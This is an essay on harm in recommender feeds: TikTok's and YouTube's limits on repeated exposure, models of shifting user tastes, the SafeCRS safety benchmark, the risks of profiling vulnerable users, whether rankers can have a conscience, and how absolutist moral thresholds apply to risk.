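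TikTok has named the themes but has not specified how much repetition it tolerates. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that on this question TikTok's 2025 risk report states only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok rates the risk to users' well-being as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supports the lower rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. The European Commission, which reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed in November 2026, considers dispersion ineffective, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

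TikTok had a change meant to prevent repeated exposure, but withheld it from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to test the effect on engagement. Stanciuc (2026) reports this in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, citing a document that Bloomberg obtained. Nasca was in the group that did not get the change. Withholding it would be much easier to defend if the purpose had been to measure well-being, because a control group is a good way to find out whether a safeguard works, and TikTok could not have been sure in advance that this one would. Measuring engagement shows a company how a safeguard affects its business, but gives little evidence of whether anyone is safer.

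YouTube limits repeated recommendations to teenagers. It started in autumn 2023 with three categories of video and now has six, according to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*. The categories are videos that:

- compare physical features and idealise some types over others
- idealise particular fitness levels or body weights
- show social aggression, such as intimidation or fights without contact
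- portray teenagers as cruel, or encourage them to ridicule others
- portray delinquency or negative behaviour
- give unrealistic or bad financial advice

YouTube chose these with a committee of outside advisers on child development and media. It argues that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they repeatedly see messages about ideal standards. Like TikTok, it does not disclose how many such videos it allows or over what period, and its description of the policy includes no measurements of the effect.

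### When recommendations change the viewer

Limits on sequences also matter because recommendations and tastes can reinforce each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed a woman who recognised herself in TikTok videos about ADHD. After watching them for two years, she saw a doctor, received a diagnosis and started treatment, which she said changed her life for the better. Now she can't get the videos off her feed, and skipping them doesn't seem to help. They become stranger and less trustworthy as she scrolls.

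A feed can narrow because the system gets better at guessing what a person already likes, or because the videos change what the person likes. In the second case, the person takes the new taste to other apps and websites. Audits that measure drift towards harmful themes record what the feed shows, so they can't easily separate these two causes.

Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, modelled changing tastes mathematically. Three of the six researchers worked at Meta. Their model is generous to platforms because it assumes that the recommender system never recommends a harmful item. Users may find harmful items elsewhere if they ignore the recommendations.

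At each step, the platform shows a few harmless items, and the user clicks one with probability p. Otherwise, the user picks something from everything available on or off the platform, and a fraction q of those picks are harmful. The chance of harm is therefore (1 − p)q. The platform wants many clicks and little harm, so it maximises

p − λ(1 − p)q

where λ is the penalty weight on harm. If tastes never change, q is constant, and the formula can be rewritten as (1 + λq)p − λq. This is highest when p is highest, whatever the value of λ. A platform that treats tastes as fixed could add an enormous harm penalty and still recommend exactly what maximises clicks. This is the model's first main result.

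The result changes once people's tastes respond to what they choose. The model represents tastes and items as lists of numbers, and each choice moves the person's tastes, on average, as follows:

uₜ₊₁ = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)uₜ

Here uₜ is the person's current taste, v is the item just chosen, and u₀ is an inherent taste that never changes. A larger α means items attract people more strongly, and a larger β means the inherent taste pulls them back more strongly. Under certain conditions, tastes settle at a stable point, and the platform should compare recommendations by the clicks and harm they produce there.

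Suppose, as an invented example, that violent but permitted films get clicks 80% of the time, and that people who watch them come to choose harmful content in 30% of their own picks. Comedies get clicks 75% of the time, and the harmful share is 10%. The chance of harm is then 6% with the violent films and 2.5% with the comedies. With λ = 1, the violent films score higher, at 0.74 against 0.725. With λ = 5, the comedies score higher, at 0.625 against 0.50. The penalty affects the choice in this example because the recommendations affect q.

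Chee and colleagues proved that one natural way to find the best recommendations can give arbitrarily bad results. It chooses the best recommendations for a person's current tastes, calculates where those tastes will settle, and repeats. Because each round treats tastes as fixed when choosing, λ never influences the choice. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would shift the person's eventual tastes, and considers both changes together.

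They tested it on simulated users based on real film ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. These are the results for science fiction films:

| Method | Clicks on recommendations | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for changing tastes | 81.2% | 3.7% |
| Treating tastes as fixed | 74.9% | 5.4% |
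| Alternating between recommendations and tastes | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Recommending at random | 38.5% | 12.9% |

The paper reports that its method performed "up to 77% better", but that figure is relative to random recommendations, on a score that combines clicks and harm. In this genre, the method did about 37% better than treating tastes as fixed. For fantasy films, the alternating method did almost exactly as well as the new one.

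No real person's tastes changed in this experiment, and a severe rating is only a stand-in for harm. In the model, people are also always drawn towards what they choose, although real people sometimes get bored or disgusted. The model is useful because it shows how harm can follow even from perfect filtering. Sixty permitted diet videos might make someone more likely to look for pro-anorexia material on another site, and the platform's harm scores would not reflect that search.

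A platform using this solution would choose recommendations partly for their effect on a person's future tastes, to steer that person away from harm. Chee and colleagues cite researchers who regard recommendations that shift people's preferences as a form of manipulation.

### Adapting to one person's sensitivities

A limit on a theme treats everyone the same way. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt recommendations to individuals who ask an LLM for a film or game. In their opening example, someone with a phobia of firearms wants a film in which a woman fights monsters, and it is for an eight-year-old girl. *Resident Evil* matches the requested plot but is violent and full of guns, so *Coraline* is a better choice.

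The researchers built a benchmark, SafeRec, that covers 24,408 films and 9,722 games. It has 20 sensitivities for films, such as squeamishness about gore or distress at animal deaths. IMDb users have rated films from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) on five kinds of content, and each sensitivity gives those ratings different weights:

risk = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (3 Σ wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the film's rating for content type i, and wᵢ is that type's weight. For someone who is squeamish about gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes have a weight of 0.3. A film with severe violence and mildly frightening scenes scores (3 + 0.3)/(3 × 1.3), or 0.85, and anything at or above 0.66 counts as unsafe. Some content overrides the formula. If volunteers on Does the Dog Die?, a website that lists distressing content, report that an animal dies in the film, its risk is 1 for a person who wants to avoid that.

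An LLM reads a Reddit thread in which someone asks for recommendations, and picks one sensitivity the person might have from the list, or none. The researchers then add a stock sentence to the person's request, such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please." Because the request states the sensitivity explicitly, SafeRec tests whether the recommender respects a stated sensitivity much more than whether it can detect an unstated one. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

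SafeCRS, their training method, has two stages. First, GPT-4o writes lists of films, and the researchers delete the unsafe ones using SafeRec's risk scores. A smaller model learns from these examples to explain briefly what it is leaving out and then give a list of safe films. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several lists and receives a reward for each. The reward has three parts:

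- It goes up when a film matches one that Reddit users recommended in the original thread.
- It goes down for each unsafe film, by 1 in first place but only 0.29 in tenth, because people are more likely to act on suggestions near the top.
- It goes up if the list has exactly ten films.

Matches are rare, while the safety and length rewards give the model feedback on every list. If the researchers had added the raw rewards together, the model might have learned to be safe but never learned to recommend well. They put the rewards on a common scale before combining them, and gave matches by far the largest weight.

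| Model | Unsafe films in the first five | Reddit users' choices found in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without this training | 35.1% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without this training | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after the first stage | 2.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after both stages | 1.2% | 11.1% |

The advertised reduction of "up to 96.5%" is the difference between GPT-5.2's unsafe share on films, 35.1%, and the trained Llama model's, 1.2%. GPT-5.2 still found about a quarter more of the films people had recommended. Most of the safety gain came from the first stage. On games, the unsafe share was 4.0% for GPT-5.2 and 1.9% for the same Llama model, a reduction of a little over half.

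The main comparison leaves out a simple alternative: letting GPT-5.2 write its list and then deleting every film that SafeRec marks as unsafe. This would require no training and would remove all the violations SafeRec can measure, though it would shorten the lists. The reference answers are also imperfect. People who checked 50 test cases judged that the films kept as correct answers respected the stated sensitivity only 74% of the time.

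The people with the most at stake are rare in the film data. Sensitivity to self-harm and suicide accounts for 0.82% of cases, or about 10 of the 1,212 test conversations if the mix is the same there. A system could fail all of them and still have an excellent average score.

### Protecting vulnerable people without profiling them

Few people tell a video app that they have an eating disorder, so a platform that wants to treat users with the disorder differently has to infer who they are. But that inference is itself sensitive health information, which the person never chose to disclose and may not know exists.

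Such a label can also easily be wrong. In one SafeRec conversation, a person who had just watched *Manchester by the Sea*, a drama about grief, asked for more powerful films because they wanted to think about life. The LLM labelled this person as sensitive to how films portray mental health. The mistake harms nobody in a benchmark, but a real platform might store the label and hide films from the person for years without telling them.

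As with rare kinds of harmful post, even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 1% of users have an eating disorder, and a model flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else, about 85% of the people it flags don't have one.

It would be strange to let platforms use predictions to hold people's attention but not to protect them. A platform that fills someone's feed with sad videos has already predicted that this person will watch them. TikTok also estimates its users' ages, and Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal analysis of the time spent on the app by users it predicted were under 15. Still, an explicit label such as "probable eating disorder" is more dangerous than a list of numbers inside a ranking model, because an employee could search for it, an advertiser could target it and a thief could sell it.

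A platform can avoid labelling individuals by applying the same limits to everyone, as dispersion can. It still has to record how much of each theme a person has recently seen. A decaying sum can reduce that record to one number per theme, which soon fades, and the system needs no information about why the person watched. YouTube's approach requires only the user's age group, but it doesn't protect vulnerable adults, and it depends on identifying which users are teenagers.

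Platforms can also ask people what they want. Martin reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. A person could then avoid diet videos without telling anyone about an illness. A conversational system could use such a request once and then delete it, without building a profile.

This depends on people using the controls and on the controls working. Chapman and Steinberg found very low adoption of other safety tools, such as break reminders and parental controls, often below 2% of minors. They also cite an internal TikTok document suggesting that minors lack the self-control to limit their own screen time. New York's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that the company gave thousands of people fake versions of safety tools, including one for resetting recommendations (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens,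 children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

A moderate limit for everyone, which people could tighten, would protect those who never open the settings. Some people would be worse off. The woman with ADHD watched videos on one theme for two years before she saw a doctor, and a strict limit might have delayed her diagnosis.

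## Whether a ranking system can have something like a conscience

When a recommender skips a diet video because a viewer has already seen too many, it does what a considerate friend might do. Whether that amounts to a conscience depends on what we mean by the word, which can refer to at least five abilities:

- Detection: registering a moral difference, such as the one between praising a beating and reporting it.
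- Firmness: refusing to trade that difference away for something else, such as engagement.
- Self-application: judging one's own conduct by it, and not only other people's.
- Extension: applying it sensibly to cases that nobody foresaw.
- Answering to reasons: acting because of whatever makes the act right, and acting differently when those reasons change.

We expect a person with a conscience to have all five. Software can have one without the others, so it makes sense to check them separately.

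### Four rankers compared

| Ability | Engagement only | Harm penalty | Hard limit | LLM ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Only where it helps to predict engagement | As good as the harm score | As good as the harm score | From written instructions |
| Firmness | None | Up to a price | Complete above the threshold, none below it | Depends on how the system uses the answers |
| Self-application | None | None | None | Possible, if it receives a record of the feed |
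| Extension | Predicts engagement with new posts | As far as the classifier generalises | As far as the classifier generalises | Often further, because it can interpret a policy |
| Answering to reasons | None | None | None | Partial and hard to verify |

A system that ranks only by engagement may place a news report about a beating above a clip admiring the beating for one viewer and below it for another. The order depends on each viewer's habits, even when it happens to match a moral judgement.

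A hard limit is firmer than a harm penalty, but it can still involve a trade-off between harm and revenue. If the company considered its lost revenue when it chose the threshold, revenue affects what the limit allows, even though the limit looks absolute.

Applying moral judgment to its own conduct is harder for a ranking system, because a harm score describes the post and not the system's act of recommending it. A limit on repeated exposure comes closer because it counts what the system has already shown. But neither a harm penalty nor an exposure limit checks whether holding people's attention is an acceptable goal. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, makes this objection to a recent method for aligning AI agents, in which moral scores influence how an agent reaches its goal but not whether it should pursue that goal.

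An LLM can apply a general rule about encouraging injury to an unforeseen case, such as a new kind of dangerous stunt, where a fixed classifier may need new labelled examples. It can also explain its verdict, which looks like responding to reasons. But the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict, so it needs testing. Researchers could keep the footage of the beating the same and change only the caption. The verdict should change if the caption goes from admiring to appalled, but not if only its dialect changes. Real systems can fail this kind of test, as Malik and colleagues found when signs of a speaker's ethnicity flipped some LLMs' verdicts.

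Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish a right action from a fitting response. In their example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes performs the same action for an irrelevant reason. A ranker that demotes the admiring clip because violent posts put off advertisers would be like the second donor, and it would presumably stop demoting such clips if advertisers changed their minds.

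### What a recommender's learned features contain

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict engagement from how well the two lists match. Training adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions, without anyone deciding what each number stands for. As a result, two posts tend to get similar embeddings if similar people engage with them.

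Embeddings could reflect a moral difference between two posts if the posts attract different audiences. If fans of street fighting watch a clip that admires a fight and news readers watch a report on it, the two posts will end up with different embeddings. The difference may disappear if the same people watch both to the end, because keeping it would not improve any prediction.

Researchers can use a probe to look for information about moral content in a recommender. They freeze the recommender, collect its embeddings of labelled items, train a small classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings, and test it on new items. Penha and Hauff (2020), in *What does BERT know about books, movies and music?*, probed a language model for knowledge useful in recommendation, including items' genres. Ganhör and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with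 Adversarial Training*, showed that a classifier could infer users' gender from the internal features of a recommender trained only on what people watched or listened to. Neither study tested for moral content. Speculatively, if viewing habits can reveal gender, they might also reveal a taste for glorified violence.

A convincing probe for moral content would need pairs of posts about the same event, with similar footage and similar predicted engagement, in which one post praises the violence and the other reports it. Without these matched pairs, the probe could succeed by detecting the topic or the audience. Researchers could also train the probe on posts about violence and test it on posts about eating disorders, to see whether the features contain anything as general as approval of harm.

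Even a successful probe would show only that the features contain the information. To find out whether the ranking uses it, researchers would have to alter that part of the features and see whether the order changed. If nothing in the ranking formula counts against harm, good detection can make a feed worse, because a recommender trained on engagement could separate admiring clips from news reports very accurately and put the admiring ones first for everyone who enjoys them.

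### Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics have tried to build moral behaviour into software for more than twenty years. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen divided the methods into top-down, where a designer programs the machine to apply an ethical theory or a set of rules, and bottom-up, where the machine learns from examples or experience. Platforms usually combine a written policy, which is top-down, with a classifier trained on people's labels, which is bottom-up.

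Yaacov summarises well-known weaknesses in both traditions. Fixed rules adapt badly to new situations and leave out whatever the chosen theory ignores. Systems that imitate human judgements can't transparently justify their own judgements, and they absorb people's biases. Combining the methods doesn't automatically help, because a hybrid can have both rigid rules and opaque learning.

Much recent work uses reinforcement learning, which trains software with numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed this work and found that most papers changed the reward or the policy (the rule that selects actions). Most did not explicitly state their ethical assumptions. Researchers generally compared their systems with ones that had no ethics, rather than with systems based on a different ethical theory. Some tests were very simple, such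 as a vegan version of Pac-Man, used in two papers, in which eating the ghosts was wrong. Success in such a game shows that a reward can discourage a forbidden action, but the hard part for a recommender is deciding which actions to forbid.

A reward also sets the standard for whether the agent's behaviour is moral. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with Cake or Death, a problem designed by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether the ethical action is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, but can ask a companion first. In one possible state of the world, killing earns a reward of 3, and the best policy is to ask and then do whatever earns the reward. Abel and colleagues considered this policy sensible, but Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, by the problem's standard, killing three people is the morally best action in that state. An agent can follow its moral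 standard perfectly and still do something appalling if whoever wrote the standard made a mistake.

Another objection is that a single reward leaves room for only one kind of moral reason, while real choices involve several. A graphic video of police violence may distress viewers, invade the victim's privacy and expose a crime, and a single harm score of 0.4 doesn't show which of these considerations produced it. If the victim's family then gives permission to show the video, the system should drop the privacy objection and keep the other considerations, which it can't do if it stores only the total.

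Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose a structure that keeps more of these differences. They treat norms as constraints that an action either satisfies or breaks, and values as objectives that an action can promote to different degrees. The system then chooses

a* = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

where s is the situation, a is an action, v is the value to promote and AR is the acceptable region, the set of actions that the norms allow. A feed that excludes posts above a harm threshold and ranks the rest by engagement has exactly this form. The formula also allows v to be something better than engagement.

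Programmers can turn constraints into penalties and objectives into rules, but Sileno and Zurek warn that the converted versions are not equivalent to the originals in practice. For example, a designer can replace the objective "pursue the viewer's well-being" with a rule requiring the action that currently scores best. An agent following that rule can't revise its choice when new evidence arrives about how viewers are doing.

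In their framework, the choice of default also matters for unforeseen cases. A permissive default accepts everything that no norm forbids, while a restrictive default accepts only what a norm permits or requires. The permissive default would let a new kind of video into the feed whether it was harmful or harmless, and the restrictive default would keep it out. Neither default involves judging the video itself. Sileno and Zurek accept that norms can be incomplete or out of date, and they treat checking them as a separate task that has to continue for as long as the system runs.

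Yaacov wants the software to do more of this checking. His proposed system would gather arguments from several moral theories, discard those that fall below a universal moral threshold, and weigh the rest according to the situation and local culture. He criticises earlier pluralist systems for picking one theory per decision, and newer ones for adding up scores from different theories. Adding scores goes wrong when the system has misunderstood the situation in a way that deliberation would have revealed, because the scores then apply to the wrong problem.

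Yaacov's proposal is conceptual, and he reports no test of it. The deliberative system would be far too slow to run on every post, although he suggests using it to train a faster one. The main difficulty is the universal threshold. The system would learn it from moral theories and from cases in which following a theory leads to indefensible results, but somebody has to decide which results are indefensible. People who disagree about whether a platform should show a graphic war video will probably disagree about that too.

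### Where the moral judgement lies

One view is that a harm score merely summarises what annotators thought. The clearest version of this argument concerned Delphi, a system for answering questions about everyday ethics that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Delphi was trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. It could make some fine distinctions, such as accepting killing a bear to save your child but not to please your child.

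Talat and colleagues (2022) criticised the project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. The training data recorded what particular people said about short descriptions of situations, so a model trained on those data predicts what such people would say. Presenting that prediction as a verdict on what is right turns a description of people's judgments into a prescription, and averaging those judgments hides the disagreement among the annotators.

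Talat and colleagues' argument seems right for harm scores trained on human labels. People also learn morality from others, but they can come to see that their parents were wrong, so their judgements are not just summaries of what their parents thought. A classifier's training counts every departure from the labels as an error, so it cannot reveal that the labels themselves are mistaken. The argument applies less directly to an LLM that receives a written policy, because the policy can conflict with what most annotators would say.

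Others would say that a system needs only reliable behaviour to represent a moral distinction. We credit a child with understanding cruelty, without inspecting the child's brain, once the child recognises it in new situations, ignores irrelevant details, and changes the verdict when the facts change. If software sorts praise from reporting equally well across new events, languages and styles, it seems arbitrary to deny that the software represents the difference.

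This is a strong argument about detection and extension, and it sets a demanding standard that Delphi didn't meet when it first appeared. Users could get it to approve of terrible acts by adding that the acts would make everyone happy. The argument is much weaker as an account of conscience as a whole, because a system can track a distinction reliably and use it for any purpose. For example, identifying videos that glorify violence is also useful for making propaganda.

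A third view places conscience in the people and institutions that run the system. They choose the categories, set the thresholds and decide how much weight to give engagement. They can also regret a decision, explain it to someone it hurt, or resign over it. When Meta deleted its demotion rule for unsafe reporting about suicide, nothing in the ranking system could object. Wallach and Allen use the term "operational morality" for machines whose moral significance is entirely under the control of their designers and users. The term fits a ranker with a harm penalty.

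The best objection to this view is that no person sees most of the decisions. An employee may approve a threshold without being able to picture the millions of posts it will affect, and an LLM may notice a problem in one of those posts that nobody at the company would have seen. That is a reason to credit the software with some detection and extension, but it doesn't transfer responsibility to the software, just as a hospital remains responsible for its patients after it installs a good alarm.

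Some philosophers use "moral agent" more broadly. Knoks and Slavkovik cite a definition by Floridi and Sanders that includes any system whose actions can cause moral good or evil. A system can meet this definition without having a conscience, and even a ranker that optimizes only for engagement would qualify. Knoks and Slavkovik treat the definition as a stipulation, useful for insisting that designers reduce the harm such systems do.

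The evidence suggests that current rankers can do part of what a conscience does. They can detect some moral differences and extend them to new cases, though with many mistakes, and they can apply a limit more consistently than most people would. People still have to judge whether the limit and the goal are right, and take responsibility for the result.

### Why an absolute ban becomes a threshold

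A rule that has no exceptions takes one line of code, so firmness seems to be the easiest part of a conscience to program. But the system can apply the rule only to what it can measure. For example, a rule against showing videos that glorify violence becomes a rule against showing videos with a high harm score.

Moral philosophers have studied this problem in theories that forbid certain actions whatever the consequences. Kant held that one must always keep a promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe that it is always wrong knowingly to punish someone for a crime they did not commit. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith asked what such a theory should say when we are unsure whether an action is of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers, which apply directly to a feed:

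- Forbid every action with any chance of being the forbidden kind. Every video has some tiny chance of glorifying violence, so the platform could show nothing.
- Forbid only actions that are certain to be the forbidden kind. Classifiers are never entitled to complete certainty, so the ban would never apply.
- Forbid actions whose chance of being the forbidden kind is above a threshold, t. This is what a hard limit does.

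Only the threshold is workable, but any particular value is hard to justify. If 1% is an acceptable risk of doing something absolutely forbidden, it is unclear why 2% isn't. The rule that sets thresholds by weighing missed harms against wrongful demotions can supply a number, but an absolutist refuses to weigh the forbidden act against anything.

Jackson and Smith's main objection is that permissible risks add up. In their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others by accident. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

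If the threshold is 10% and each of two skiers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent, the theory permits shooting each one, considered alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

An absolutist could reply that we should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single shot carries a 15% risk, so the theory would forbid it while allowing two shots with the same result. Similarly, if each video in a feed must pass the threshold separately, the platform is allowed to show 200 videos one after another as the viewer scrolls. If it loads the same 200 videos as a single page, the combined risk may be far too high. The number of requests the app makes to the server shouldn't matter morally.

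The combined risk in a feed rises quickly. If each video independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful video among 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To keep that chance down to 1%, the risk per video would have to be about 1 in 20,000. For a million people who each watch 200 different videos, it would have to be about 1 in 20 billion, and no one can guarantee a risk that low with any classifier.

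The 87% figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If they come in clusters, for instance because the classifier misses a new slang term, fewer people will see a harmful video, but those who do may see several. The expected number of harmful videos is still two per 200.

### Can absolutism survive the objection?

Two replies to Jackson and Smith appeared in the same journal in 2008. Hawley's *Moral absolutism defended* has received much less attention in later discussion than the reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch. They argue that rights belong to individuals, so we should apply the threshold to each person's risk separately. Each skier faces an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, which is below the 10% threshold, so on their view you may shoot both. The 15% chance of wronging at least one skier doesn't count, because neither skier faces that risk individually.

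This is a good answer for the skiers, but whether it works for a feed depends on who might be wronged. If the danger is to people who appear in the videos, 200 videos may put 200 different people at a small risk each, and the feed is permissible under this answer. But if the danger is to the viewer, one person bears all 200 risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Huemer, as well as Jackson and Smith, have raised this problem of repeated risks to one person. Huemer thinks such cases are rarer than those involving different people, but they are the normal case on a recommender.

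Huemer's other objection is that a limit on each person's risk can favour spreading harm widely. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A 10% threshold forbids the first option but allows the second, because no inhabitant faces more than a 10% risk. By the same reasoning, a platform could show a video encouraging suicide to a random 5% of its 10 million users. The video would be certain to reach 500,000 people, yet showing it would satisfy a 10% limit on each person's risk. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's rule therefore can't be the only limit.

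Another defence is to limit the total risk of a sequence of actions. Huemer objects that a society holding millions of trials would exceed any reasonable limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person, even with very careful courts. If each jury had its own limit, a jury that had already convicted someone on slightly weaker evidence might need stronger proof in its next case, which would be unfair to everyone involved.

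A risk limit for each viewer is easier to defend, because the risk accumulates for the same person over the day. It would work like a limit on repeated exposure, but would track the cumulative probability of harm instead of the number of videos on a theme. The limit would have to be realistic. If a platform allowed each viewer a 10% chance per day of seeing at least one harmful video, and every video carried a 1% risk, the feed would have to stop after ten videos. At a risk of 0.05% per video, it could continue for about 210. Authors might complain that their posts reached light users but not heavy ones, although feeds already treat viewers differently for much less serious reasons.

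A company might also say that it never intends to promote violence, only to show people what they will watch. Some absolutists forbid only intended harm. Huemer considers a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender and then argues that he did not care whether the people he killed were innocent. This defence fails because the pilot had good reason to believe they were innocent. A company that has scored a video as likely to glorify violence has a similarly weak defence if it recommends the video anyway.

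### Giving harm a finite weight

Huemer concludes that we should give up absolute priorities. If wrongdoing that is certain counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of wrongdoing should count with weight p × W. This has the same form as subtracting a harm penalty from engagement, and it avoids the paradox because small risks add up to larger ones consistently. However, it also allows a large enough benefit to justify any action.

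Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that almost all absolutist theories can give plausible verdicts about risk if they use a more flexible form of decision theory. One option is to compare actions first by their probability of breaking an absolute rule, and to consider other benefits only if there is a tie. In a feed, the village fair, with a harm score of 0.01, would then always outrank the news report at 0.05, and engagement would hardly ever matter. Lee-Stronach softens the approach by ignoring very small probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A platform would have to apply this rule to everything a person sees in a day rather than to each video, since 200 negligible risks may not be negligible together.

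The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option that suits a ranking system better, which is to cap the total value of the benefits and treat the forbidden act as worse than that cap could offset. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person.

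A platform could do the same by capping engagement at 1 and setting the penalty weight λ at 10. A post that is certain to be harmful then scores at most 1 − 10 = −9, below any harmless post. With a 10% chance of harm, the most popular post possible scores 0, the same as a harmless post that nobody wants to see. However widely the admiring clip of the beating spreads, the cap keeps its engagement from offsetting the penalty. But the penalty also lowers posts that carry only a small risk. With λ at 10, the news report scores 0.1 and the village fair scores 0.4, so people who want to know about the beating have to scroll past the fair to reach the report.

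## Letting users and communities set the limits

A penalty strong enough to rank a news report of a beating below a post about the village fair might suit someone who has recently survived an assault, but it would frustrate a neighbour who wants to know whether the street is safe. A single penalty will serve at least one of them badly, so the platform could let each person choose their own.

People can have good reasons either to see or to avoid the same material. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see the misinformation their friends and family were seeing so that they could talk to them about it.

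Platforms that apply central rules also misjudge minority speech. The same paper cites studies in which the platform treated posts as hate speech after members of minority groups called out racism and repeated the words people had used against them. User-set limits are only a partial remedy, because a post's reach depends on other people's settings. If a classifier gives a high hate score to a post that quotes a slur, the post disappears for every reader who has chosen a strict limit on hate, including those who would have sympathised. Letting readers choose a different classifier would help people who write such posts more than letting readers set limits.

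### Ranking a feed by 19 values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that lets people choose which values their feed promotes. They took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic motivations, such as caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and power. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to support each other and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

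GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and the descriptions of any links, and rates how strongly the post supports each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The post's score is then

w · v = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the post's rating for value i and wᵢ is the user's weight for it. The system sorts posts by this score and keeps X's original order for ties.

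In an invented example, a user sets caring to 1, tolerance to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the other values at 0:

| Post | Caring | Tolerance | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks to neighbours who sheltered refugees | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| A joke about cats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An insult aimed at refugees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A politician's boast about a hospital he funded | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

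The insult ties with the joke because ratings can't go below 0, so a post that attacks a value gets the same rating as one that is unrelated to it. This user can use the tolerance slider to raise tolerant posts, but not to push intolerant posts below neutral ones. The boast would rank above the joke if it expressed a little more caring, so even a weight of −1 is a penalty and not a hard limit.

The researchers checked the labels on about 4,500 X posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, while an individual rater's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model was therefore slightly closer to the consensus than a typical rater, although it did worse on stimulation, achievement and personal security. An error of about one point is still substantial, because most posts score 0 on any given value.

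### Could people recognise their own values?

The first experiment, in March 2025, involved 141 American X users. A browser extension collected posts from their For You feeds, and a 57-item questionnaire measured how much they prioritised each value. Each participant then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, four times. One feed was in X's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the participant's top values first. Participants picked the feed that better reflected that value.

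Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. If those who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, participants recognised the value in about 52% of trials. They chose correctly 90% of the time for caring but only 47% of the time for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others), though that value was tested in just 17 trials.

In July 2025, 250 other people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. Some could move only one slider, while others could move up to two, three, four, five or all 19. Each person then tried to tell their own feed apart from X's version in a test with new posts.

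| Sliders changed | Correct choices | Share truly recognised, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one | 61.5% | 23% |

Recognition dropped between one slider and several, then didn't fall much further. The evidence for this drop is weaker than it looks in the table. The planned test for a steady decline with each extra slider was not significant, and the researchers added the comparison between one slider and several after seeing the data. In a smaller follow-up, 69 people compared their feed with a random shuffle instead of X's order. Those who could move one slider chose correctly 71.1% of the time, compared with 69.4% for those who could move all 19. People may have originally found it hard to tell their feed from X's partly because X's ranking already contains some of what they ask for.

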